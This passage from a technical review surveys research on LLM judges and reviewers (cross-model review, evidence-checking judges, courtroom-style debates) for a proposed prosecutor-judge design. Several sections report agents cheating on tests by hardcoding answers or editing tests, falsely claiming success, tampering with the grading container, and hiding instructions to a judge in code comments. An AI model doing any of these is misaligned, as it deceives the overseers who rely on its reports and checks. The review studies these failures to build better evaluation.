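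The reviewers also unanimously rejected a defect in the image library lcms2 that later turned out to be real and received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal estimates that the process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. This figure shows how strict the process was, but it can't show how accurate it was because no one knows how many of the rejected candidates were real. After the OpenSSL mistake, Agarwal made an empirical test a standard step.

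*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a way to test a judge's objection by running the code. When the judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the method runs both versions on the same tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the verdict changes to acceptance. If both fail, the result is ambiguous, because the extra tests may demand too much or the fix may be wrong.

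A judge that checks installations could do the same on a copy of the container. If the charge is that a missing package caused a crash, the judge would install the package and rerun the command. If the command works, the charge was right about the cause. If it still crashes in the same way, the missing package isn't a sufficient explanation. This test would address the hardest part of the SetupX judge's task, deciding whether the setup caused a failure, but it would take more than one or two commands.

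### Whether the second model has to be different

Song compared second reviews by the same model and by different models. The experiment used 30 artifacts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Song ran 90 review sessions in each of ten conditions. Claude reviewed its own work in four conditions, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed it in the other six.

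One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 22.0. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 of the 85 (41.2%) found by both.

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the artifacts where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference is 4.1 points (interval −2.1 to 10.3), so Song can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a stronger one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%. In Song's reanalysis of public data from another benchmark, replacing one of two reviews with a different model's review changed coverage by only 0.5 points (interval −1.2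 to 2.2).

In the experiment, both reviewers searched the whole artifact for errors without seeing each other's findings. Neither ruled on charges, so the result supports using two different prosecutors more directly than using a different judge. Counting every error that either reviewer finds also doesn't remove false charges.

#### Findings that match no planted error

Many of the charges may have been false. Of the findings that Song could analyse, 75% of Claude's (1,106 of 1,480) and 72% of the other models' (1,988 of 2,759) matched no planted error. Song's scoring counts all of these as false, but some may be real. Claude wrote the artifacts and probably made its own mistakes before the errors were planted, and a reviewer gets no credit for finding those mistakes. The matching was also automatic, based on location, keywords and error type, so it could miss a correct finding that was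 worded differently. Nobody checked the unmatched findings by hand, so the true share of false charges is unknown.

A different model can also make false charges of its own. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the other models' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. When checking an installation, such a reviewer might claim that a new package version does not exist.

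#### Problems with the records

Song gives several reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output, because another Claude session copied the findings into files. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining records are unverified.

The headline figures also come from favourable runs. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. Language may have widened the gap. The artifacts and the answer key were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the run behind the headline comparison were in English, which made keyword matches less likely. Some of Claude's apparent misses may therefore be correct findings written in English.

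#### What one model can do with separate contexts

A model can correct some of its own errors if it gets new evidence and a narrower task. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had a model attempt each task ten times, producing reports, spreadsheets or code. One copy of the model then investigated claims that differed between attempts, and another challenged claims that appeared in all ten. A third copy ruled on their findings, chose the best attempt and revised it. With Claude Opus 4.8 in every role, the average score across five benchmarks rose from 49.6 for a single attempt to 56.1.

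When the two investigations shared one continuous session, the average fell by 0.8 points with both Opus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This supports dividing the search, but it doesn't test whether the model that rules should be separate from the one that investigates. A single agent that checked and revised the attempts with the same tools is a closer comparison. With Opus, it scored 53.1, and the divided system scored 0.7 points higher, at 53.8, without its library of written advice on what to check. With Gemini, the difference was 0.6 points. Most of the divided system's advantage over a single agent therefore came from the advice, not from the division of roles.

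Errors shared across attempts remained hard to catch. On one benchmark, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Choosing among the attempts improved the score by 6.1 points on tasks where they disagreed, but by only 0.6 where they agreed. The copy that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct one. In about 70% of the cases where it upheld a wrong claim, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed an error in a later step.

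Agarwal's field study gives a rough estimate of how much a critic from a different model family adds after several rounds of checks by models from one family. The final critic rejected about five candidates that had survived the earlier stages, around 3% of all rejections. In one project, it also found errors in three of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved. Agarwal did not run the process without the critic, but if these rejections were correct, they removed mistakes that the first family's reviewers had all missed.

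Running the second review in a fresh session may also matter. In Song's experiment, asking Claude to look again in the same conversation gave an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for one review in a fresh session. No other condition differed significantly from the fresh review.

The experiments differ too much in their tasks and measures for a ranking, but the table shows what each one compared.

| Task | Second check | Comparison | Result |
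|---|---|---|---|
| Grading proofs (Shao and colleagues) | A trained model checks the reported issues | Verifier before and after training with this check | Quality of analyses 0.85 before, 0.96 after, graded by the checking model |
| Olympiad proofs (Huang and Yang) | Optional review of the bug report; five passes to accept | Best of 32 attempts | Five of six problems solved; effect of the review unknown |
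| Security findings (Moutesidis) | A second model compares findings with recorded evidence | No second check | Precision 47.1% with the check, 35.3% without |
| Written requirements (Ball) | A second model scores each issue | No second check | Invented issues 4% with the check, 19% without; loss of real issues unknown |
| Code review (Qiu and Gill) | A critic disputes the comments | One reviewer, F1 0.495 | F1 0.457 at first, 0.533 with the evidence rule |
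| Defects in software and standards (Agarwal) | Repeated attempts to disprove, then a test | None | About 79% of candidates rejected; accuracy unknown |
| Planted errors (Song) | A second search by a different model | A second search by the same model | 56.7% found with different models, 42.7% with the same model |
| Reports, spreadsheets and code (Zhang and colleagues) | Two investigations in separate contexts | Both in one context | 0.8 points higher with separate contexts |

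## How LLM judges compare with human labels and known answers

Several research teams have tested LLM judges against human labels, planted faults or programs that check the agent's results. The error rates give a rough idea of how often a capable model misjudges an agent's work, and of what reduces the errors. They don't carry over directly to the SetupX judge, because most of these judges grade a whole run or a single written requirement, and few see another model's charges.

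### Why percentage agreement misleads

Suppose an agent installs 100 projects and 90 of the installations are sound. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the correct label 90 times but catches none of the defective installations. A more useful judge that catches five of the ten defective installations and wrongly rejects five sound ones also agrees with the correct label 90 times.

Cohen's kappa separates the two by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

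κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge accepts a share v of the runs and a share s is labeled sound, then C = vs + (1 − v)(1 − s). For the judge that accepts everything, v is 1 and s is 0.9, so C is 0.9 and kappa is 0. For the more useful judge, v and s are both 0.9, so C is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44.

Many researchers instead report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 also has a misleading baseline. If half of the runs belong to the class the judge is meant to detect, a judge that puts every run in that class has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%.

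### Judges that gather evidence

*AJ-Bench* compares the same models as judges with and without tools. Its 516 trajectories come from 155 tasks in web search, data systems (file systems and databases) and office software. The tools let the judge search the web or inspect a reconstruction of the environment as the agent left it. With them, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. The gain depended heavily on the task. For GPT-5-mini, it was 31 points on PowerPoint files but less than two points on databases.

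For the file-system tasks, the researchers kept up to three successful and three failed trajectories per task, so the two classes were roughly balanced. Ten of the 13 judges without tools scored below the 66.7% that a judge could get by giving every run the same label. Tools did not make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1% overall, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. More reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5-mini did better at medium effort than at high.

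F1 combines false passes and false failures, so these scores don't show which of the two the tools mainly prevented. The quality of the labels also varies. Scripts assigned the labels for data systems and office software, and people then checked them. Annotators labelled most of the search tasks, but for 27 search trajectories the label is a majority vote among six language models, so the scores on those measure a judge's agreement with other models.

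#### Checking each claim against its source

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, report errors in both directions. Their system, Sauron, grades an agent's work against a list of written criteria and divides the job much as SetupX does. An investigator searches the trajectory and the final state of the environment, and proposes cited claims such as "the saved report gives the Amazon total as $1,147". A separate verifier retrieves the cited source and checks each claim, using software to compare exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a model judges it after seeing only the claim and the cited passage. A final check accepts the investigator's verdict on a criterion only if the verified claims support it. Unlike a prosecutor, the investigator also has to prove that a criterion is met.

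The main test used 100 episodes in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked as a personal assistant, handling requests such as auditing a user's subscriptions. People had labelled 2,586 criteria, about 30% of them as unmet. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, Sauron found unmet criteria with a precision of 94% and a recall of 97%. Gandalf, a judge that can inspect the final state but not the trajectory, had a precision of 90% and a recall of 94%. A judge that read only the agent's final response had an F1 of 65%. The system from Zhuge and colleagues can inspect both state and trajectory but had an F1 of only 52%, so access alone doesn't make a judge accurate. Its designers built it for code-writing tasks, which may partly explain its low score.

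Small error rates on single criteria would add up under a pass rule like SetupX's, as they do for groundless charges. Sauron's precision implies roughly 48 false alarms among some 1,800 satisfied criteria, or about 2.7%. An episode has 26 criteria on average. If the errors were independent, an episode that satisfied all 26 would have about a 49% chance of avoiding any false alarm ((1 − 0.027)^26). Errors probably cluster in badly worded criteria, which would raise that chance.

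The team also tested Sauron with parts removed, using 860 criteria. F1 fell by 15 points from 96% without access to the trajectory. Removing the check on claims instead lowered F1 by three points and cost by 40%. Removing only the model that checks interpretive claims produced the same three-point drop, so checking exact values separately added almost nothing. The three-point drop is close to a direct measurement of what a second check adds to a good investigator. It would matter under SetupX's pass rule, but it is much smaller than the gain from access to the trajectory.

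#### Planted faults

Sanayei and colleagues also built 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean run and a copy containing a planted fault. The faults include fabricated claims, shortcuts that exploit the evaluation, and writes that silently fail to change the environment. The other judges in this test are Autorubric, which normally reads only the response, and Archipelago, which compares the environment before and after the run.

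| Judge | Evidence available | Faulty runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Final response | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, extended | Response and full trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, extended | Final state and full trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes in state | 58% | 50% |
| Zhuge and colleagues' system | State and trajectory | 78% | 42% |
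| Sauron | State and trajectory | 97% | 2% |

Many of the faults leave no sign outside the trajectory, so the judges without access to it had little chance of doing well. The extended versions, which saw the whole trajectory, give a fairer comparison. They did worst where the trajectory and the state conflicted. When an agent's write had silently failed, both flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while Sauron separated clean runs from faulty ones perfectly. A judge has to compare the trajectory with the state to find this kind of fault, and giving it the whole trajectory does not ensure that it will.

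Sauron's designers also designed the faults, and a fault planted from a template may be easier to recognise than an agent's own mistake. TRAIL, an existing collection of 148 recorded runs, contains 841 real errors that annotators marked by location and type, but it has no environment to inspect. On the 117 runs that answered general research questions, Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol found 73% of the marked locations and matched both location and type for 44%. On the 31 software-repair runs, it found 43% of the locations and matched both for 10%. These were the best results with that model. They measure only recall, so marking extra places that have no error doesn't lower a judge's score.

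A prosecutor has to identify the specific defect, which is harder than noticing that something went wrong during a repair, because the judge in SetupX can only test an allegation that names the right defect.

#### Knowing where to look

*VeriCUA* shows how much the choice of check matters. Its judge decides what to inspect, and a separate model carries out the inspection in the live application. The benchmarks' own programs labelled the 614 test trajectories, which came from desktop, mobile and web tasks. To exclude unreliable labels, the researchers kept only trajectories that had the same outcome in six repeat executions.

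Without special training, judges ranging from a four-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 68% to 70% of runs, averaged over the three kinds of task. Training the small model on the results of its own checks raised its agreement to 74%. On the desktop tasks, the trained judge reached 82% when it could request two rounds of inspection and 74% when it could request none.

One task required the agent to disable a feature called Presenter Console. An untrained judge asked the inspecting model to confirm that the feature was off, and the model spent nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge's request also named the menu that contains the setting, and the inspection took two steps. The prosecutor should likewise include the location of the evidence in a charge, because a SetupX judge with one or two commands has too few to search for it.

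The team also used the trained judge to provide rewards while training another agent. The judge then agreed with the labels 81.4% of the time, with a false-failure rate of 4.6%. False failures can account for at most 4.6 of the 18.6 points of disagreement, and most of the rest must be failed runs that the judge accepted, which means an agent trained this way receives many rewards for work it hasn't done.

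#### Programs written by a model

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that the programs Veritas writes to grade agents' work erred mainly by rejecting correct work. With missing verdicts counted as errors, Veritas reached a kappa of 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on software repair and 0.47 on command-line tasks.

The instructions and supporting software strongly affected kappa. Seven general coding tools, all running the same model, had kappas from 0.16 to 0.73 on the customer-service tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed Veritas's rules for how strictly to compare results but kept its library of domain requirements, kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the model wrote more checks and rejected more correct attempts. A prosecutor with a long list of requirements and no guidance on which deviations matter would probably also file more groundless charges.

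### When the label is wrong

A judge can disagree with a human label without being wrong. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 criteria on which Sauron disagreed with human annotators. In 48 of them, Sauron read the criterion more strictly than they did, for example by rejecting work over a single subclause. In 62 of the 65, the dispute was about what the criterion meant, not what the evidence showed.

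Automated tests can be poor labels too. Zhang and colleagues describe how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The cleaned version kept 500 of the remaining tasks, but the tests for 26 of them turned out a year later to let incorrect repairs pass.

To avoid training or testing against such errors, Zhang and colleagues certified each task before taking labels from its official test. The test had to accept a reference solution, reject some wrong attempts and give the same result three times. They also removed individual checks from the test to see whether any of their constructed attempts would expose the gap, and they settled surprising verdicts by hand. A validation study of SetupX would need a similar process, because two careful people may disagree about whether a missing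 optional package is a defect.

### Judges that look for cheating

Some judges decide only whether an agent earned its score or exploited a weakness in the test. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with editable test files. An agent could cheat by storing the expected answers in its program or by changing the tests. The judge read the problem and the final program but could not run anything.

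On the 145 problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as judge made one false accusation and missed no known case of cheating across two agents' submissions. Two other judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. But the whole set contained only 12 cases of cheating, and the published rates imply that only about four were on clearly specified problems. A judge that missed half of all cheating would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues manually reviewed mainly the submissions that a detector had flagged, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were honest, so the study can't rule out cheating that every detector missed.

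The definition of cheating affected the results more than the judge's mistakes did. Some programs solved small inputs properly but guessed on large ones, which Gabor and colleagues considered undesirable but not clear cheating. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions under the strict definition and 25.3% when such guesses also counted.

Longer and more varied tasks are harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5. Its judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. If both rates apply to those 789 runs, the judge caught 15 cases of cheating and flagged about 35 honest runs. It classified about 95% of runs correctly, yet roughly 70% of the runs it flagged were honest. If half of the runs had involved cheating, the same error rates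 would make only about 5% of the flagged runs honest. A second check on each flagged run is therefore most valuable when real defects are rare.

#### Two judges with the same mistakes

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build prediction models from artificial data. Each dataset contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set. In one, the test rows were near-copies of training rows, so an agent could copy the answers instead of predicting them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged 1,258 runs, each from a file containing the agent's actions, final program and recomputed scores on both test sets.

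The two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On the task where the data were pure noise, they agreed on 86.4%, but kappa was only 0.52. Claude flagged 11.7% of those runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72%. A program can score above 50% on random labels by luck, and the judges differed on when to treat such a score as cheating.

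Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases, and kept 25 after excluding unclear ones. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25. The judges agreed with each other on 23, but on five of those both differed from the human label, so they shared five of the six errors each made. These are not general error rates, because the cases were few and chosen to be hard. The results do suggest that on borderline cases a judge may miss most of another judge's mistakes, even when the two come from different companies.

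In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or higher counted as an attempt at cheating, and 0.85 or higher as an exploit. They report that other leading models sometimes agreed poorly with each other and that the question needs more human review. Cut-offs probably add to the disagreement, since two judges can give a run nearly equal scores, such as 0.28 and 0.32, but different labels. SetupX avoids a numerical cut-off, but its judge must also reduce a matter of degree to a yes-or-no answer when it decides whether a dependency is essential.

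#### What re-examining convictions can measure

An easy way to audit a judge is to re-examine the runs it ruled against. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, as part of a system that checks recorded benchmark scores. The system first reruns the benchmark's grader and compares the result with the agent's claim of success. If the grader confirms that the run failed, the system records a false claim. A model then re-examines each false claim, and a majority of three votes decides whether to confirm or drop it.

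Such a review can find wrongful convictions, but it can't find the guilty runs that the first check cleared. Take 100 invented runs, 20 of them convicted. If a perfect reviewer overturns five convictions, then 75% of the convictions were correct. The rates of false failures and false passes still depend on the 80 runs that nobody re-examined:

| Defective runs among the 80 acquitted | False failures | False passes |
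|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 85, or 5.9% | 0 of 15, or 0% |
| 20 | 5 of 65, or 7.7% | 20 of 35, or 57% |

The review gives a fairly good estimate of the rate of false failures but leaves the rate of false passes almost unknown. Measuring the false-pass rate requires checking a sample of the acquittals or using a set of planted faults.

Sediqin and colleagues would rather miss a cheat than accuse an honest run, and they count a run as honest when the vote on whether the agent made up an answer is split. Even so, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) on a set of professional tasks cleared all four of their checks. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes cleared them. A pass can fail the checks without any cheating, because one of them requires a task to stay in the same score range over five runs. On the second benchmark, instability was the main reason for failure.

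### Choosing between two attempts

Some judges compare two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Zhang and colleagues also tested Veritas on this, with 75 pairs of responses to instructions and 51 pairs of coding answers. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge as correct only if it picked the human-preferred response both times, so a judge that always picked the first response would have scored zero. Veritas was right on 92% of the instruction pairs and 98% of the coding pairs, and most of the general tools did about as well.

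A judge can be highly accurate at comparing pairs of attempts without being qualified to certify a single one. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound, and a judge must choose between two independent attempts without the option of rejecting both. Both are sound in 9% of pairs, exactly one in 42%, and neither in 49%. If the judge picks correctly in 90% of the mixed pairs, it chooses a sound attempt about 47% of the time (9% + 0.9 × 42%). This is a useful improvement on 30%, but more than half of the chosen attempts are still defective.

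Comparing two installations is also easier than judging one because some problems affect both equally. If a weather server is offline, the download test fails in both installations and a judge comparing them can ignore it, whereas a judge of a single installation has to work out why the test failed. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for a team that generates several installations and keeps one, but it provides little evidence about whether the SetupX judge can tell a real charge from a groundless one.

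### Favouritism, confident reports and hidden instructions

Judges could favour work by models from their own family. To test this, Prasad and colleagues measured the gap between their two judges' flag rates on agents from other companies, then checked whether it changed on agents from the judges' own families. Claude was more lenient towards Claude agents by 0.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 was more lenient towards GPT-5.4 agents by 2.5. Both intervals include zero and have upper limits between four and five points, so the bias is small or absent on this task, where the judges were given the hidden test scores. It could be larger when the evidence is less objective.

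A larger danger is that the judge accepts an agent's false claim of success. Advani, cited by Sediqin and colleagues, measured how well LLM judges separate false claims of success from true ones, and no configuration had an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a test with planted faults, Autorubric did worse than guessing when it read only the agent's response, flagging 68% of clean runs and 51% of faulty ones.

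Comparing the claim with the environment is a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer-service run in which the database contained no record of an identity check. A program written by a general coding tool accepted the run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. The program from Veritas rejected it because Veritas prompts the model to treat the database state as decisive whenever it is relevant to a requirement.

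Gabor and colleagues note that hidden tests are less vulnerable than LLM judges to prompt injection, but do not measure the difference. Their judge reads the whole program, so a comment in the code could contain instructions to it. The judge's accuracy on programs without such comments doesn't show how it would respond to programs with them.

An agent can also mislead a judge that runs commands by tampering with the evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and relied on the output. Fu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. The SetupX prosecutor works in the container that the setup agent built. If the agent had replaced a command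 such as `python`, both the prosecutor and the judge could receive false results.

### What the prosecutor and the judge each need

Recall matters most for the prosecutor, and Sauron's results suggest two ways to raise it. The prosecutor should have access to both the trajectory and the container, and its instructions should require it to compare them, because judges that were only given both still missed writes that had silently failed. A recall test should include real errors as well as planted ones, because Sauron caught 97% of the runs with planted faults but matched only 10% of the errors in TRAIL's software-repair runs by location and type.

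A judge should uphold real charges much more often than groundless ones. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this. If 80% of a prosecutor's charges are real, a judge that upholds every charge is right 80% of the time but adds no information. An evaluator should report how often the judge upholds real charges and how often it upholds groundless ones, using charges that the prosecutor filed. The sample should give extra weight to borderline charges, because the *BAITBENCH* judges shared most of their errors on those.

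A clear written standard may help the judge more than a stronger model would. Sauron disagreed with people mostly because it read requirements too literally, and Veritas became much less accurate without its rules on how strictly to compare results. For SetupX, the standard would have to specify when a missing optional package counts as a defect and what evidence is enough to blame the project instead of the setup. Without such a standard, a judge may lean towards conviction because it sees only the prosecutor's argument.

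## Experiments with a defence, a jury or a debate

SetupX has no defender, so the judge alone has to find the facts in an installation's favour. If models tend to believe an accuser, the judge will fail sound installations. A defender might correct that tendency, but it might also persuade the judge to dismiss true charges. The experiments below tried defenders on court cases, program code, written text and factual claims, but not on installations.

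### Guilty bias in predicted verdicts

In legal judgment prediction, a model reads a description of the facts of a case and predicts the court's verdict. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, argue that these descriptions follow the prosecution's account even when the court acquitted, and that models accept it as neutral fact. They call this guilty bias and measure it by the false guilty rate, the share of innocent defendants whom the model convicts. They also report the share of guilty defendants whom it acquits. In checks of an installation, the corresponding measures are the share of sound installations that the judge fails (false failures) and the share of faulty ones that it passes (false passes).

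Their system decides in turn whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each step, an LLM acting as judge gives a provisional ruling, the same LLM acting as lawyer writes a defence, and the judge rules again after reading it. A ruling for the defendant at any step ends the case.

In one case, a man held down an attacker who had just stabbed him, and the attacker died. The judge first ruled that the force was excessive because someone had already taken the knife away. The lawyer added no new facts but pointed out that the attacker was still threatening to kill the man and that the man had phoned the police twice while holding him down. The judge then accepted that the man had acted in self-defence.

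Jeong and Lee tested the system on 3,412 real Korean judgments, 2,121 of them acquittals. The comparison system follows the same three steps without a lawyer.

| Model | Innocent convicted, no lawyer | Innocent convicted, with lawyer | Guilty acquitted, no lawyer | Guilty acquitted, with lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% | 29.9% | 1.2% | 36.1% |
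| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 19.1% |

With Qwen, the share of correct verdicts rose from 44% to 78%. With Llama, both correct and false convictions increased when the lawyer was added. The effect also varied between commercial models. The false guilty rate fell from 76.8% to 62.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 59.7% to 58.5% for GPT-4.1 mini.

On a set of cases with artificially written innocent defendants, Qwen convicted 23.2% of them with the lawyer and 56.4% when an ordinary critic, which only checked the reasoning, replaced the lawyer. A second opinion alone did not help, so the lawyer's specific duty to look for doubt seems to matter.

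That duty also leads to more wrongful acquittals. On the same cases, removing the lawyer cut wrongful acquittals from 21.6% to 2.0% but raised wrongful convictions to 38.8%. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, the version without a lawyer would make slightly fewer mistakes overall, 20.4% against 22.4%. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that makes verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". They accept more wrongful acquittals because a wrongful conviction is worse. Someone who grades software agents has no such reason to prefer false passes over false failures.

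The lawyer also requires extra computation. In a timing test, the Qwen version made 7.2 model calls per case, compared with 4.0 without a lawyer. Debate-Feedback, an earlier system whose debaters all receive the same instructions, made 8.0 calls but read and wrote about three times as much text as the system with the lawyer. On the Korean cases, Debate-Feedback with Qwen convicted 43.0% of the innocent and acquitted 5.3% of the guilty. Its two error rates averaged 24%, the same as for the system with the lawyer, but the balance between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals was different.

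A SetupX judge is probably less biased than these models. The legal models had only a text that presents the accusation as fact, and many of the real acquittals rested on a lack of proof, which such a text may not reveal. A SetupX judge can check an accusation itself, for example by trying to import the library that the prosecutor says is missing. The legal result is more relevant when the dispute is about whose fault a crash was, rather than whether it happened.

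### Mock trials for program code

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel. It introduces VulTrial, a mock trial with four roles that looks for security flaws in code. A "security researcher" alleges vulnerabilities, a "code author" refutes each one or concedes it and proposes a fix, a moderator summarises both sides, and a review board rules on each allegation. As in SetupX, one upheld allegation is enough for a guilty verdict, but VulTrial counts only those that the board considers severe and urgent.

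The test used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions. One function in each pair was vulnerable, and the other was harmless but at least 80% identical. Adding up the published results for pairs gives the following rates for GPT-4o, with a moderator that the researchers had trained on 50 example pairs:

| Version | Vulnerable functions caught | Harmless functions flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
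| No code author | 78% | 74% | 5 points |
| Code author decides, with no moderator or board | 96% | 97% | −1 point |

Without a defence, the board convicted far more often, whether or not the function was vulnerable. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a judge who hears only an accuser leans towards conviction. The last column shows how well each version separates vulnerable code from harmless code. The defence improved this separation by about six points, but the interval runs from −1 to 13 if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The defence mainly made the board more lenient.

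Widyasari and colleagues instead emphasise the share of pairs with both labels correct, which was 22.1% with the defence and 14.5% without it. That measure can mislead, because labelling each function by coin toss would get both right in 25% of pairs.

The bottom row of the table is for a version without an independent decision-maker. The code author conceded at least one allegation against nearly every function, and a single concession meant a guilty verdict. A defender that tries to sound reasonable can therefore be a poor safeguard.

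The paper also reports that performance collapsed when the researchers removed the moderator. But all four figures for that experiment are identical, to two decimal places, to those from a different experiment in which three of the roles had extra training, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Removing both the moderator and the code author gave results close to those from removing only the code author, so the moderator may matter much less than the paper concludes.

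Training the defence to argue better reduced the share of vulnerable functions caught from 60% to 21%. The untrained code author conceded about twice as many allegations as it refuted, while the trained one refuted four times as many as it conceded. Extending the trial from one round to three didn't help either. The accuser dropped some allegations under pressure, and the defender conceded a growing share of the rest. The gap between the two rates shrank from ten points to seven.

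The full trial with GPT-4o cost about four times as much per function as a single call to the same model. It is fairer to compare VulTrial using the cheaper GPT-3.5, which cost $7.46 for the whole test, with single calls to GPT-4o, which cost $8.10. The trial labelled both functions correctly in 15.6% of pairs, compared with 9.2% for the single calls, but it also got both wrong in 14.3%, compared with 6.7%. At similar cost, the trial had no real advantage in telling the two kinds of function apart.

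The study also includes GPTLens, an older system in which an auditor lists alleged vulnerabilities and a critic scores them. Its structure is the closest to a prosecutor and judge. With GPT-4o, it caught 66% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 62% of the harmless ones, so the critic removed too few false allegations to be useful, despite instructions to be harsh. Like the VulTrial board, the critic could read the code but not run it. *TitanCA* (2026), a pipeline for finding vulnerabilities, nevertheless uses the four VulTrial roles as the final filter for open-source code.

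### Courtroom designs for grading text and claims

Other researchers have used courtroom roles to grade writing, compare answers and check facts. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) scores texts such as news summaries. A grader proposes a score, a critic attacks it, a defender answers the critic, and the grader decides whether to change the score. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide* (D3; Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) compares two answers to a question. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the arguments, and a jury of models with assigned personas, such as a retired ethics professor, votes on the winner.

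*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) presents PROClaim, which checks claims about COVID-19. One side argues for a claim and the other against it, and both search for new evidence during the debate. The sides then swap positions and argue again, and three judges based on different models vote on the full record. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether a chatbot's response is unsafe. An attacker and a defender argue from passages of a written safety policy, and a judge scores the threat.

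*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) reports the most neutral test of the idea. In its "3-Ply" system, a plaintiff argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, a defendant argues that it is no, the plaintiff replies, and a judge decides.

| System | Compared with | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourtEval | One grader | Correlation with human scores 0.62, against 0.52 | About 3 times the runtime per round |
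| CourtEval | A grader and a critic, with no defender | 0.62, against 0.59 | One more role per round |
| D3, one round | One judge | Agreement with people 85.1%, against 72.5% | 3.6 times the tokens |
| D3, one round | ChatEval, a group discussion | 85.1%, against 78.2% | 1.1 times the tokens |
| PROClaim | A plain debate with one judge | Accuracy 81.7%, against 71.7% | 11 times the tokens |
| PROClaim | One call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence | 81.7%, against 85.8% | Two full debates and three judges, against one call |
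| CourtGuard, on GPT-OSS-20B | One judge told to reason first | Accuracy 87%, against 85% | At least 5 calls, against 1 |
| 3-Ply | One call to the same model | Average F1 within 1.5 points | 4 calls, against 1 |

(Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes.) Of these comparisons, only D3 against ChatEval used nearly equal amounts of computation. The others can't separate the benefit of courtroom roles from the benefit of using more computation.

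#### What the defender and the advocates contribute

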